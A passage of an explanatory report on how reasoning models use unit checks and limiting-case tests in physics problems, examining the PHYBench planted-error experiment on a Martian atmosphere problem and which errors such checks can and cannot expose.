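# Unit checks and limiting-case tests in reasoning models: robustness without understanding?

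## What are unit checks and limiting-case tests, and why would a language model use them?

Unit checks and limiting-case tests are quick consistency checks, which test a formula without repeating its derivation. A unit check compares the physical dimensions of the two sides of an equation. A formula for a distance, for example, must give a length, so if it gives a mass, there is a mistake. In a limiting-case test, the solver sets a variable to zero, infinity or another special value where the correct behaviour is already known, and checks that the formula matches it. Physics students learn both checks early, and some language models now run them in the long working they write before answering. This makes the models' successes harder to interpret, because a model that recovers from a mistake in a physics solution may have understood the physical situation, or may only have detected that the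 units did not match.

### Reasoning models and the reward for a right answer

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI built one such model, which puts its trace between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Reasoning models were still new at the start of 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have since become mainstream. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* adds that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

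In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach the right answer, but a program can check whether the final answer is correct. The grader can then score the answer without looking at the working, which is called answer-based reward.

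DeepSeek-AI applied it in a fairly pure form to a precursor model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the working and the answer in their proper places, and neither part depended on what the working contained. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the training procedure scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

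Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. Suppose also that one of the correct attempts began with an algebra slip, which the model fixed after writing that the units disagreed. Training makes that whole attempt more probable, including the check. Over many questions, unrepaired slips will appear mostly in wrong attempts, while checks that rescue an answer will appear in correct ones. Because the scores depend only on the final answers, training favors checks that catch mistakes, whether they rest on physical insight or on bookkeeping.

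DeepSeek-AI's records fit this account. During training, the precursor's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Three experts listed words that signal reflection, including "check", "verify", "mistake" and "wait", and the model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These word counts don't establish that the model checked its work more, because responses also grew longer during training, which may account for part of the rise, and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

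However, *FABSVer* (2026) reports that models trained on answer-based reward tend to be overconfident and often judge their own wrong solutions correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to produce solutions barely improved its ability to verify them, and sometimes harmed it, whereas explicit training in verification helped a great deal. So answer-based reward can favour checking without making the model a dependable judge of its own work. One guess is that it mostly encourages quick, specific checks, like comparing units, and does less for the general ability to tell sound solutions from unsound ones.

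The trace may also have no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with answer-based reward. They then cut its traces short at successive points, made it answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. Accuracy generally improved with training, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the trace. On some tasks, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any working. The answer did reliably come to depend more on the trace on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points, and the model could learn many of the other tasks without written working. A long physics derivation probably does require written working, but a unit check in the trace still does not prove that the check caused any correction.

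### Units, dimensions and the unit check

A unit is a standard amount, such as a metre or a mile. A dimension is what the unit measures, in this case length. Kilometres per hour and metres per second are different units with the same dimension, length divided by time. JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of measurement, formally defines the dimension of a quantity as its dependence on base quantities such as length (L), mass (M) and time (T), written as a product of powers without any numerical factor. For example, force has dimension MLT⁻².

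A unit check relies on the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same dimension. MIT course notes (2017) give this rule as [F] = [f(a₁, …, a_N)], where F is a physical quantity, f is the formula proposed for it, and the square brackets mean "the units of". It follows that terms added together in the formula must have the same dimension, since a length plus a speed is meaningless. The exponent in an expression like e^(−bt) must also be a pure number, so if t is a time, b must have units of one divided by time.

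The notes apply the rule to a particle of mass m under a push that fades with time, F₀e^(−bt). If the particle starts at position x₀ with velocity v₀, its position is

x(t) = x₀ + v₀t + F₀t/(bm) + (F₀/(b²m))(e^(−bt) − 1)

Every term should be a length. In the third term, F₀ is in kg·m/s², t in seconds, b in 1/s and m in kilograms, so the kilograms and seconds cancel, leaving metres. If a solver miscopies the last term and writes b instead of b², that term comes out in metres per second, a speed rather than a length, and the check exposes the error. The mismatch is a cue, meaning a feature of a wrong expression that lets a consistency check expose it. To find this error, the solver needs to know only the units of each symbol and the rules for cancelling them, not how particles move.

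### The limiting-case test

Limiting-case tests also require an expectation that the formula cannot supply. According to the MIT notes, the formula must approach "what we expect" for the quantity as a parameter aᵢ approaches some value A. That expectation has to come from knowledge of the situation or from memory of similar problems.

The fading push has three natural limits. If F₀ goes to zero, nothing pushes the particle, so it should move at constant velocity, and the formula reduces to x₀ + v₀t. If m goes to infinity, a finite push should not change the motion, and the formula reduces to the same expression. If b goes to zero, the push never fades, so the particle should accelerate steadily, and the last two terms combine into F₀t²/(2m), the result for a constant force. If the solver had the wrong sign in front of the last term, the units would still match and the limits for F₀ and m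 would still be correct. Only the limit for b would reveal the error, because the position would go to infinity.

*Strategies for Solving Problems* (Morin, 2007), a chapter of a physics textbook, explains that extreme cases are useful because people's intuition about them is generally much better than their intuition about ordinary values. Most people can say that a ball dropped in thick air starts to fall as if there were no air, but hardly anyone can say offhand how fast it falls after three seconds. Morin also cautions that "small" has no meaning for a quantity with units, since a year is short for a galaxy and a hundredth of a second is long for an atomic nucleus. A limit must therefore be stated in terms of a pure number, so "small b" in the example above means that the product bt is much less than 1.

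Morin also recommends testing limits at several stages of a calculation to locate an error, which suits a long reasoning trace as well as a long page of algebra. According to both Morin and the MIT notes, a failed check proves a formula wrong, while a passed check shows only that this particular test has not refuted it.

### Two masses over a pulley

A standard first-year physics problem shows how much room for error remains after an answer passes a check. A light string runs over a frictionless pulley, with masses m₁ and m₂ hanging from its ends. The problem is to find the acceleration a of m₁, taking downward as positive.

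The derivation, which the teaching notes *Atwood's Machine* set out, applies Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to each mass. Gravity pulls m₁ down with force m₁g, where g is the acceleration of free fall, and the string pulls it up with tension T. The same tension pulls m₂ up against m₂g. Because the string does not stretch, m₂ rises exactly as fast as m₁ falls:

m₁g − T = m₁a

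T − m₂g = m₂a

Adding the two equations removes T and leaves (m₁ − m₂)g = (m₁ + m₂)a, so

a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

The formula has the right units, because a mass divided by a mass is a pure number and g is an acceleration. The notes also include an instruction to check simple limiting cases. If m₂ = 0, nothing hangs from the other end of the string, so m₁ should fall freely, and the formula gives a = g. If m₁ = m₂, the masses balance, and the formula gives a = 0.

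Now take a different formula, a = g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²). It is wrong, and it does just as well:

| Test | g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), correct | g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Units | acceleration | acceleration |
| m₂ = 0 | g | g |
| m₁ = m₂ | 0 | 0 |
| m₁ = 2 kg, m₂ = 1 kg | g/3 | 3g/5 |

The two formulas give different answers only at ordinary values, where 3g/5 looks plausible because it is less than g and has the right sign. To see that it is wrong, a solver has to go back to what the formula describes. With masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, the unbalanced pull is the weight of one kilogram, and it has to move three kilograms, so the acceleration is g/3.

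The wrong formula is less unusual than it looks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) tries to guess the answer to the same problem from units and special cases alone. Units show that a/g can depend only on a pure number built from the masses. A convenient choice is x = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which changes sign when the masses swap places, just as the acceleration does. Then a/g = f(x) for some unknown function f. The special cases fix f at three points: it equals −1 when x is −1, 0 when x is 0, and 1 when x is 1. The simplest curve through those points is the straight line f(x) = x, which the course calls an educated guess and which is correct. But infinitely many other curves pass through the same three points, including the wrong formula, f(x) = 2x/(1 + x²).

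### The thesis under examination

In *PHYBench*, a collection of 500 original physics problems, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning models use unit checks and limiting-case tests to compensate for weak semantic reasoning, which produces or corrects an equation based on what the physical situation means. In their view, models are good at symbolic reasoning, which transforms existing equations. When the researchers planted errors in partial solutions, recent reasoning models often recovered, but the researchers concluded that they did so largely through "compensatory strategies" such as these checks. They called this pseudo-genuine reasoning. On this view, a model may look robust because it runs the checks, but may fail when the checks can't detect an error.

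If they are right, a model should correct errors that leave a cue, such as inconsistent units, and miss comparable errors that do not. It should also lose much of its robustness when it cannot check its work. The errors need to be comparable because an error without cues may also be harder to spot, for people as well as for models. The best evidence would come from writing the same physical misunderstanding in two ways, one that leaves a cue and one that does not.

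If a model consistently corrected errors without cues, that would count against the thesis, especially if it gave the physical reason for each correction and could apply it to a changed version of the problem. So would evidence that the model corrects errors just as well without the checks in its trace. Finding unit checks in a trace is weak evidence either way, since competent physicists run them too. The pulley problem is a small version of this test. Given the formula with the squares in it, one solver might check the units and the two special cases, find nothing wrong and carry on, while another might object that the string has to move both masses, so the denominator should be their sum.

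## Which errors can these checks reveal, and which pass unseen?

The wrong pulley formula passed its unit check because a ratio of masses has no units, so the check can't detect a mistake in how the formula uses that ratio. The Buckingham pi theorem generalizes this to other dimensionless quantities, so a solver can work out in advance which errors a unit check can expose.

### What a unit check leaves open

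Suppose an equation relates n physical quantities, and at most k of them have independent dimensions, meaning that none of their dimensions is a product of powers of the others. By the Buckingham Pi theorem, the equation reduces to a relation between n − k dimensionless groups, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel, such as a height divided by a planet's radius. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* traces the idea to a method Lord Rayleigh proposed in 1877, and notes that two other authors published the theorem before Edgar Buckingham did in 1914.

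The proof rests on the fact that a law of physics cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or miles. A longer text from MIT OpenCourseWare sets it out in four steps. First, list the quantities that determine the one of interest, Q. Second, pick k of them with independent dimensions. Third, divide Q and each remaining quantity by whatever product of powers of those k has the same dimension, which turns it into a pure number. The equation now contains k quantities with units, and otherwise only pure numbers. Fourth, change the units. The k quantities take new values while the pure numbers stay the same, so the equation can remain true only if the k quantities do not appear in it separately. Multiplying back gives

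Q = (a product of powers of the k quantities) × φ(the dimensionless groups)

where φ is some function. Units fix the first factor, apart from the choice of which k quantities to use. They say nothing about φ, whose form, as the text stresses, has to come from experiment or from solving the problem.

Bridgman (1922), in *Dimensional Analysis*, works through the case of a pendulum. Its period t might depend on its length l, its mass m, the acceleration of gravity g and the angle θ through which it swings. Mass drops out at once, because no other quantity on the list has a unit of mass to cancel it. Length and gravity can produce a time only as √(l/g). The angle is already a pure number, so

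t = √(l/g) φ(θ)

and units do not restrict φ at all. For small swings φ is close to 2π, but for a pendulum that swings out to 90° it is about 18% larger. A unit check therefore rejects any formula for the period that contains the mass, or that omits the square root. It accepts 3√(l/g), and it accepts 2π√(l/g) for swings of any size.

A wrong formula passes a unit check exactly when dividing it by the correct formula gives a pure number. The check therefore misses wrong numerical factors, wrong signs between terms of the same dimension, and dimensionless groups that are omitted or raised to the wrong power. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives 4π as an example of a factor that the check cannot detect.

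In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) gave engineering problems to 11 language models, and experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation slips. An arithmetic slip normally changes a number but not its units, so unit checks would probably have caught few of these errors.

An analyst can also make a mistake at the first step, when listing the relevant quantities. The longer MIT OpenCourseWare text gives the example of a dyed elastic ball that hits a wall and leaves a round imprint. The width of the imprint depends on the ball's diameter, speed, density and stiffness, and on Poisson's ratio, a pure number that describes how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed. If the analyst forgets stiffness, no combination of the remaining quantities can cancel the units of speed and density. The analysis then implies that the imprint is equally wide however fast the ball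 is moving. The units are consistent, so noticing that this result is absurd takes some knowledge of how balls behave. Bridgman makes a similar point about an oscillating drop of liquid, where deciding which properties matter requires considerable physical experience and judgement. A unit check therefore relies on the physical knowledge used to draw up the list, even though it looks purely formal.

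### What a limiting case adds

As in the pulley problem, each limiting-case test constrains φ only at one point. Bridgman gives a clear example, in which two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ circle each other at a distance r. Units show that the period has the form

t = √(r³/(Gm₂)) φ(m₂/m₁)

where G is the gravitational constant. Now let m₁ be a very light satellite. Doubling its mass doubles the force on it, which leaves its acceleration unchanged, so the period cannot depend on m₁ and φ must be a constant. As Bridgman notes, this settles φ in one special case only.

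The full answer from mechanics is t = 2π√(r³/(G(m₁ + m₂))). Suppose a solver writes √(m₁² + m₂²) in place of m₁ + m₂. The units are still right, and the formula is still correct when either body is very light. But for two equal masses, it gives a period 19% too long.

A limiting-case test also requires the solver to recognize which cases can reveal an error. Hofmann and colleagues discuss a block sliding down a rough slope. At 90° the slope is vertical and nothing presses the block against it, so the block should fall freely and the formula for its acceleration must reduce to g. At 27° the formula also gives a number, but nobody knows independently what it should be, so the substitution tests nothing. Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 physicists at one university, who judged limiting cases to be harder for students than dimensional analysis.

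### Gravity above Mars

Qiu and colleagues planted their errors in a partial solution to problem 719 of PHYBench, which concerns the atmosphere of Mars. The density of the atmosphere at height h is

α(h) = ρ₀(1 + h/R_m)^(1−n)

where R_m is the planet's radius, and ρ₀ and n are constants, with n greater than 4. The task is to find the temperature T at each height. The solution needs three ingredients:

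P = αRT/μ

dP/dh = −αg

g = GM/(R_m + h)²

The first is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure P to density and temperature, with R the gas constant and μ the molar mass of the gas. The second is hydrostatic equilibrium, in which pressure falls with height because each layer of gas supports the layers above it. The third is Newton's law of gravity for a planet of mass M, and most of the planted errors alter its denominator.

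The pi theorem applies directly to this gravity term. It relates five quantities (g, G, M, R_m and h) with three independent dimensions, which leaves two dimensionless groups, gR_m²/(GM) and h/R_m. So

g = (GM/R_m²) φ(h/R_m)

and the correct function is φ = (1 + h/R_m)^(−2). Units require GM divided by the square of a length, but R_m, h, R_m + h and R_m − h are all lengths, and a unit check cannot choose between them.

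The table below applies four tests to the six planted errors: whether the units are right, whether gravity has its correct surface value GM/R_m² as h goes to zero, whether it vanishes as h goes to infinity, and whether it weakens as h increases from zero. The last row is an error made up for comparison, which Qiu and colleagues did not use.

| Error | Resulting expression | Units | h → 0 | h → ∞ | Weakens with height |
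|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GM/(R_m + h)² | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| T1: square dropped | GM/(R_m + h) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| T2: sign flipped | GM/(R_m − h)² | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| T3: square dropped, sign flipped | GM/(R_m − h) | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| T4: h dropped | GM/R_m² | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| T5: square and h dropped | GM/R_m | fail | fail | fail | fail |
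| T6: gravity inverted in the pressure equation | dP/dh = −α/g | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Additional error | GM/(R_m(R_m + h)) | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Qiu and colleagues describe T5 as a combination of T2 and T4, but flipping the sign and then dropping h would leave R_m², which is just T4. Their expression, R_m, combines T1 and T4. T6 changes the pressure equation and does not change gravity, so the tests in its row apply to the pressure gradient dP/dh. Letting gravity go to zero is a better limit for T6, because a weightless gas needs no pressure gradient to support it, but the altered equation makes the gradient infinite.

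A unit check exposes four of the six planted errors. Qiu and colleagues cite the other two, T2 and T4, as cases that lack cues for both dimensional analysis and limiting-case tests, but they are right only about the units. If h is missing, gravity has the same strength at any distance from Mars, so the limit h → ∞ exposes the error. The flipped sign passes both limits in the table, but it makes gravity grow with height. At a tenth of a radius above the surface, true gravity is 83% of its surface value, while the flipped formula gives 123%. The flipped formula also becomes infinite at h = R_m, although nothing special happens at that height. So when DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 37% with h missing, a simple check could still have exposed the error.

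T4 is also a reasonable approximation in other settings. Calculations of a thrown ball's path treat gravity as constant because h is tiny compared with the planet's radius. The problem describes the Martian atmosphere as "very thin", presumably meaning that it has low density, but a reader could take it to mean that the atmosphere is shallow. That reading comes up in one of the traces that Qiu and colleagues reproduce, written in response to the dropped square. A solver who accepts R_m² may therefore have misjudged whether an approximation applies, which is a smaller mistake than not knowing how gravity works.

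### From a wrong gravity to a wrong temperature

A solver can also run the checks on the final answer, where an error may look quite different. Combining the gas law with hydrostatic equilibrium gives

dT/dh − (n − 1)T/(R_m + h) = −μg/R

Multiplying both sides by (R_m + h)^(1−n) turns the left side into the derivative of a single product, T(R_m + h)^(1−n), so one integration gives the temperature. With the correct gravity, the result is

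T = μGM/(nR(R_m + h)) + C(R_m + h)^(n−1)

The constant C must be zero, because otherwise the last term would grow without limit far from the planet. The correct temperature is therefore inversely proportional to the distance from the planet's centre.

With the square missing (T1), the same steps give

T = μGM/((n − 1)R)

The height has cancelled, so the temperature is the same everywhere. The units are also wrong. In the correct answer, μGM/R is divided by a length to give a temperature, but here that length is missing, so the result is in kelvin-metres. A solver who missed the slip in the gravity term has another chance to find it by checking the units of the answer.

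Qiu and colleagues reproduce a response in which a model arrived at this expression and then checked it. The model substituted a constant temperature into the equation for hydrostatic equilibrium, found that it satisfied the equation, and concluded that the answer was right. But the equation still contained the planted error. Substituting an answer back into an equation tests the algebra that led from the equation to the answer, so the check would have passed with any error in the equation.

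Dropping h (T4) gives

T = μGM(R_m + h)/((n − 2)R R_m²)

The units are now correct, but the temperature rises without limit as h increases. The reference solution sets C to zero because the temperature must stay finite at infinity, and with this error no value of C can satisfy that condition. A solver who follows the same route reaches a contradiction at the last step, even if they never questioned the gravity term.

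The faulty formula also gives the wrong temperature at the surface. It gives μGM/((n − 2)R R_m), while the correct formula gives μGM/(nR R_m), so the result is too high by a factor of n/(n − 2), or 5/3 for n = 5. The faulty gravity is right at the surface, but the pressure there supports all the gas above it. With n = 5, the density falls by half over a height equal to 19% of the planet's radius, so much of the gas lies where true gravity is noticeably weaker. Constant gravity makes that gas too heavy, which raises the pressure at the ground. Because the density there is fixed, the higher pressure means a higher temperature.

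So the gravity term passes the check at h → 0, while the temperature in the same limit is off by two-thirds. The temperature error can't be used as a check, because nobody who is still solving the problem knows the surface temperature. The size of the error also depends on n. For n = 300, which describes a much shallower atmosphere, the surface temperature would be only 0.7% too high, and constant gravity would be a sensible approximation near the ground.

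The flipped sign (T2) is harder to carry through. The integral no longer contains a single power of R_m + h, and it diverges at h = R_m. A solver who expected a tidy answer would have some reason to look for a mistake.

### An error that passes all four tests

The additional error in the table replaces one of the two factors of R_m + h with R_m:

g = GM/(R_m(R_m + h))

In terms of the pi theorem, φ is now (1 + h/R_m)^(−1), but the exponent should be −2. Physically, this is the same misunderstanding as dropping the square, since both errors make gravity inversely proportional to the distance from the planet's centre instead of to the square of that distance. They differ only in the extra R_m, which restores the units. If a solver measures every length in planetary radii, so that R_m = 1, the two errors are identical and a unit check can't detect either.

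This expression has the right units and the right value at the surface, goes to zero far away, and weakens steadily with height. Any formula with φ = (1 + h/R_m)^(−p) passes the same four tests, as long as p is positive. Together, the tests establish that gravity starts at the correct value and declines to zero, but not how fast. One planetary radius above the surface, true gravity has dropped to a quarter of its surface value, but this expression gives a half.

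The resulting temperature is

T = μGM/((n − 1)R R_m)

This is the answer for the dropped square divided by R_m, so it now has units of temperature. It is finite everywhere, and for n = 5 it exceeds the true surface temperature by 25%, which nobody would notice without knowing the true value. An atmosphere at constant temperature is also a familiar textbook simplification. The main reason to suspect the answer is that it does not depend on height, although the problem asks for temperature as a function of height. A differently worded question would not provide that clue.

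The direct way to find the error is to know the inverse-square law, or the reason for it. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the power from a light source spreads over a sphere of area 4πr², so at twice the distance each square metre receives a quarter as much. The same geometry applies to gravity and rules out every exponent except 2.

A well-chosen limit would also reveal the error. If the radius of Mars, R_m, shrinks to zero while its mass and the height h stay fixed, the correct formula approaches GM/h², the pull of a point mass at distance h, while the faulty one goes to infinity. Few solvers would think of this test, because the problem gives R_m as a constant and there is no obvious reason to vary it.

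Even a unit check can expose the error if the solver adds one physical fact, that gravity outside a round planet depends only on the distance r from its centre. The five quantities then reduce to four, g, G, M and r. Only one dimensionless group remains, so φ becomes a constant, and units alone require g to be a constant times GM/r². The additional error, the flipped sign and the missing h no longer fit this form. However, part of this result comes from physics already contained in the units. As Bridgman notes, the dimensions of G follow from the inverse-square law for the force between two masses.

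Similar mistakes can occur in hospitals. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests language models on the calculations that medical physicists make for radiation treatment, including how long a machine must run, in monitor units, to deliver a prescribed dose. In some of these problems, the calibration applies at 100 + d centimetres from the radiation source, where d is the depth at which the dose is greatest, but the point to be treated is at 100 centimetres. Each monitor unit delivers more dose at this closer point, by a factor of ((100 + d)/100)², which is 1.03 for d = 1.5.

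The factor is a pure number, so omitting it doesn't change the units. It also approaches 1 as d goes to zero, so that limit doesn't reveal the omission either. In one of Nusrat's examples, leaving it out raises the machine setting by 3.0%, when the permitted error is 1%, but the result still looks ordinary. Nusrat also lists using a 1/r law where 1/r² is correct among the mistakes a physicist could make. If the physicist writes the correction as a ratio of distances, this is the same mistake as the additional Mars error, but in a calculation for a patient instead of a planet.

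## What did the experiment that identified the behaviour find?

The case for pseudo-genuine reasoning rests on two analyses. In the first, Qiu and colleagues identified where models' solutions first went wrong. In the second, they planted errors in a half-finished solution and recorded whether models still reached the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse when the planted error left the units intact, as the thesis predicts. But the published account of the second analysis covers only one physics problem, and reliance on unit checks is not the only explanation for the scores.

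### The problems and how models scored

Qiu and colleagues built PHYBench by asking 178 physics students at Peking University to contribute and refine problems, from high-school exercises to Olympiad level. Every answer is a single formula, such as 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, so a solver can't find it by eliminating options. A program simplifies the model's formula and the reference formula, then tests whether they are equivalent.

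A second score gives partial credit. It treats each formula as a tree of symbols and operations, and measures how many edits would turn the model's tree into the reference tree. If r is the edit distance divided by the size of the reference tree, then

score = 100 for an exact match, 60 − 100r for r below 0.6, and 0 for anything worse

On their project page, Qiu and colleagues interpret a score between 30 and 60 as a sign of a wrong coefficient and a lower score as a sign of a wrong structure. The scoring method does not check units, so an answer in kelvin-metres can earn as much credit as one in kelvin. They suggest adding a unit check.

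Eighty-one physics students, who each had three hours to solve eight of the problems, averaged 61.9%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same company but does not write a long trace before answering, scored about 13%.

More attempts helped little unless someone else picked out the right answer. On the 100 public problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 39% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of 32 attempts was right on 66% of problems. Taking the most common of the 32 answers gave only 42% accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 25%, 51% and 29%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models lack a reliable way of evaluating their own work. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a vote only counts answers, and no model was asked to check them. But the result does show that the checks models ran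 while solving were often not enough to make the right answer the most common one.

### Where solutions first go wrong

Qiu and colleagues distinguish two parts of solving a physics problem. Physical perception is working out which objects, variables and effects matter. Robust reasoning is carrying the resulting equations through to an answer. They illustrate failures of both with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

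In the first example, three balls of mass m hang in a vertical line, joined by strings of length l. A hammer gives the top ball a horizontal speed v₀, and the task is to find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The top ball starts to move in a circle around the support, so it accelerates upward at v₀²/l. The second ball has not moved yet, but relative to the top ball it is moving sideways at v₀, which adds another v₀²/l. The third ball shares the second ball's acceleration. The middle string has to hold up both lower balls and accelerate them at 2v₀²/l, so

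T − 2mg = 2m × 2v₀²/l

T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l

DeepSeek-R1 treated the middle string as not rotating, which removes the second contribution to the acceleration and gives 2mg + 2mv₀²/l. This result has the units of a force. It correctly reduces to 2mg, the weight of the two lower balls, as v₀ goes to zero, and it also has the right limit for a very long string. The error, which nobody planted, therefore passes a unit check and the two most obvious limiting-case tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also got the motion wrong, although Qiu and colleagues consider this step easy for an average college student.

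The second example is a mirror moving close to the speed of light while a beam of light pushes on it. DeepSeek-R1 interpreted the situation correctly and chose suitable equations, but failed to solve them.

To find out which kind of failure was more common, Qiu and colleagues located the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 problems. Most of these mistakes were in semantic rather than symbolic reasoning. They took this as evidence that semantic reasoning is the models' main weakness.

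That weakness may be smaller than the count suggests. A solution usually describes the situation before doing the algebra, so a model that makes both kinds of mistake will tend to make the semantic one first. Checks could also distort the count. Suppose a model misunderstands the physics as often as it makes algebra mistakes, but unit checks help it fix most of the algebra mistakes. The mistakes that lead to wrong answers will then be mostly semantic. That would support the claim that models rely on checks, but it would not show that they are worse at semantic reasoning than at algebra to begin with.

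### Planting the errors

The second analysis gave models a mistake they had not made. Qiu and colleagues took the reference solution to problem 719, about the temperature of the Martian atmosphere, and cut it off partway. They altered one equation, presented the result as work already done, and told the model to continue. They tested each model under eight conditions: the problem alone, the problem with a correct partial solution, and the problem with each of the six planted errors described earlier, T1 to T6.

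The altered solutions carried their mistakes through consistently. In the version with the square dropped, the wrong expression for gravity appears in the statement of the law, after substitution into the pressure equation, and after the derivative is expanded. A model that only compared lines with one another would find no contradiction. To catch the error, it had to check the expression's units, test a limiting case or use prior knowledge of gravity.

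Problem 719 was unusually easy for the models. DeepSeek-R1 solved it 97% of the time without a planted error, compared with about a quarter of PHYBench as a whole. When accuracy on such an easy problem falls, the planted error is the likely cause. However, a model can usually still get the right answer without finding the error, by ignoring the partial solution and starting again.

### Superficial, genuine and pseudo-genuine reasoning

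Qiu and colleagues sort the responses into three types. In superficial reasoning, the model carries the error forward without reflecting on it. In genuine reasoning, it corrects the error because it understands what the equation means. In pseudo-genuine reasoning, it identifies the error through a consistency check such as dimensional analysis. They reproduce one response of each type, all from the version with the square dropped.

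In the superficial response, discussed earlier, the model reached a constant temperature and confirmed it by substituting it into the faulty equation. The other two responses are harder to tell apart than one would expect from their labels.

The genuine response soon includes the objection that gravity falls with the square of the distance from the planet's centre. It gives that distance as R_m + h, followed by the correct formula, and then states that gravity at the surface is GM/R_m². The faulty formula gives GM/R_m at the surface, so comparing the two values is close to a limiting-case test with h = 0.

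The pseudo-genuine response also begins with the law of gravity. It describes the given expression as "not standard", because gravity normally decreases with the square of the distance, and then raises the possibility that the solution uses an approximation for a shallow atmosphere. The unit check comes only after that. It gives m²/s² where an acceleration needs m/s², and the response concludes that the expression is wrong.

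In this response, the model had already raised the right error as a possibility before it checked any units. The unit check seems to have ruled out a deliberate approximation as the explanation for the odd expression. It could not have supplied the correction, because R_m² and (R_m + h)² have the same units, and the model needed the inverse-square law to choose between them. A physicist reading a colleague's notes might go through the same steps. If this example of pseudo-genuine reasoning is typical, the label covers cases in which the model understood the physics and used the units as confirmation.

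A better example would be a response in which the model brought up units first and then replaced the expression without mentioning distance or the law of gravity. Qiu and colleagues may have seen such responses, but the one they printed is different.

### Accuracy with and without a unit cue

The scores are stronger evidence than the sample responses. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy separately for each planted error. The table below includes two averages calculated from those scores for this report, one for errors that a unit check can expose and one for errors that it can't.

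| Model | No planted error | Units wrong (average of T1, T3, T5, T6) | Units right (average of T2, T4) | h dropped (T4 alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | about 84% | about 38% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 97% | 86.5% | 78% |

DeepSeek-R1 was more than twice as accurate when the error made the units wrong as when it kept them right, which is what the thesis predicts for a model that relies on unit checks. The model did about equally badly on both errors that keep the units right, scoring 37% when h was dropped and just under 40% when the sign was flipped.

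Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the thesis less well. Qiu and colleagues write that its accuracy stayed within 8 points of the baseline, but their table shows a 19-point fall, from 97% to 78%, when h is dropped. That one error accounts for nearly all of the gap between its two averages. When the sign was flipped, which leaves the units correct, it still scored 95%. If Gemini's robustness came mainly from unit checks, its accuracy should have fallen on that error too.

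A more likely reason for Gemini's fall is that constant gravity is a familiar approximation, so a model could assume that the solution was making it and continue. A flipped sign can't be explained that way. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, since it also accepted the flipped sign most of the time.

The limit h → ∞ exposes the dropped h, so DeepSeek-R1 may not have run the right check. That would still be a weakness in how the model checks its work, but a different one from being unable to detect an error that no check would reveal.

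Qiu and colleagues also found that many models scored higher when the solution contained both the flipped sign and the dropped square, which the researchers attribute to "two conflicting cues". A unit check would explain this, because dropping the square makes the units wrong. A simpler possible explanation is that two errors give a model two chances to notice a mistake.

### The model that does not write a long trace

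DeepSeek-V3 had the opposite pattern to DeepSeek-R1, with a higher average on the two errors that keep the units right than on the four that don't. It did well on only two of the six errors, scoring 97% with the sign flipped (T2) and 73% with the sign flipped and the square dropped (T3). Units can't explain this, because they are right in T2 but wrong in T3.

What the two cases have in common is the flipped sign, which leaves the solver with an integral that has no simple closed form. The other four errors all lead smoothly to a short formula:

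| Planted error | Temperature that follows from it |
|---|---|
| T1: square dropped | constant |
| T4: h dropped | proportional to R_m + h |
| T5: square and h dropped | proportional to R_m + h |
| T6: gravity inverted in the pressure equation | proportional to (R_m + h)³ |
| T2 and T3: sign flipped | no simple formula |

One explanation is that DeepSeek-V3 reconsidered the gravity term only when it could not otherwise produce a tidy answer. The scores with and without the sign flip support this. The model usually failed to restore the dropped square when that was the only error, but when the sign was also flipped, it reached the correct answer 73% of the time, which required correcting both errors. The flipped sign may have led the model to recheck the equation that contained them.

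Alternatively, the model may have written R_m + h simply because that expression appears throughout the rest of the solution. That would explain the flipped sign but not the restored square. In either case, the model had a cue that came from neither units nor limiting cases, so an experiment that sorts errors only by those two checks will miss it.

The same dead end helped DeepSeek-R1 much less, at least when the units were right. Perhaps a model trained to persist through long derivations is more likely to keep working on a complicated integral, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

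### Noticing an error and correcting it

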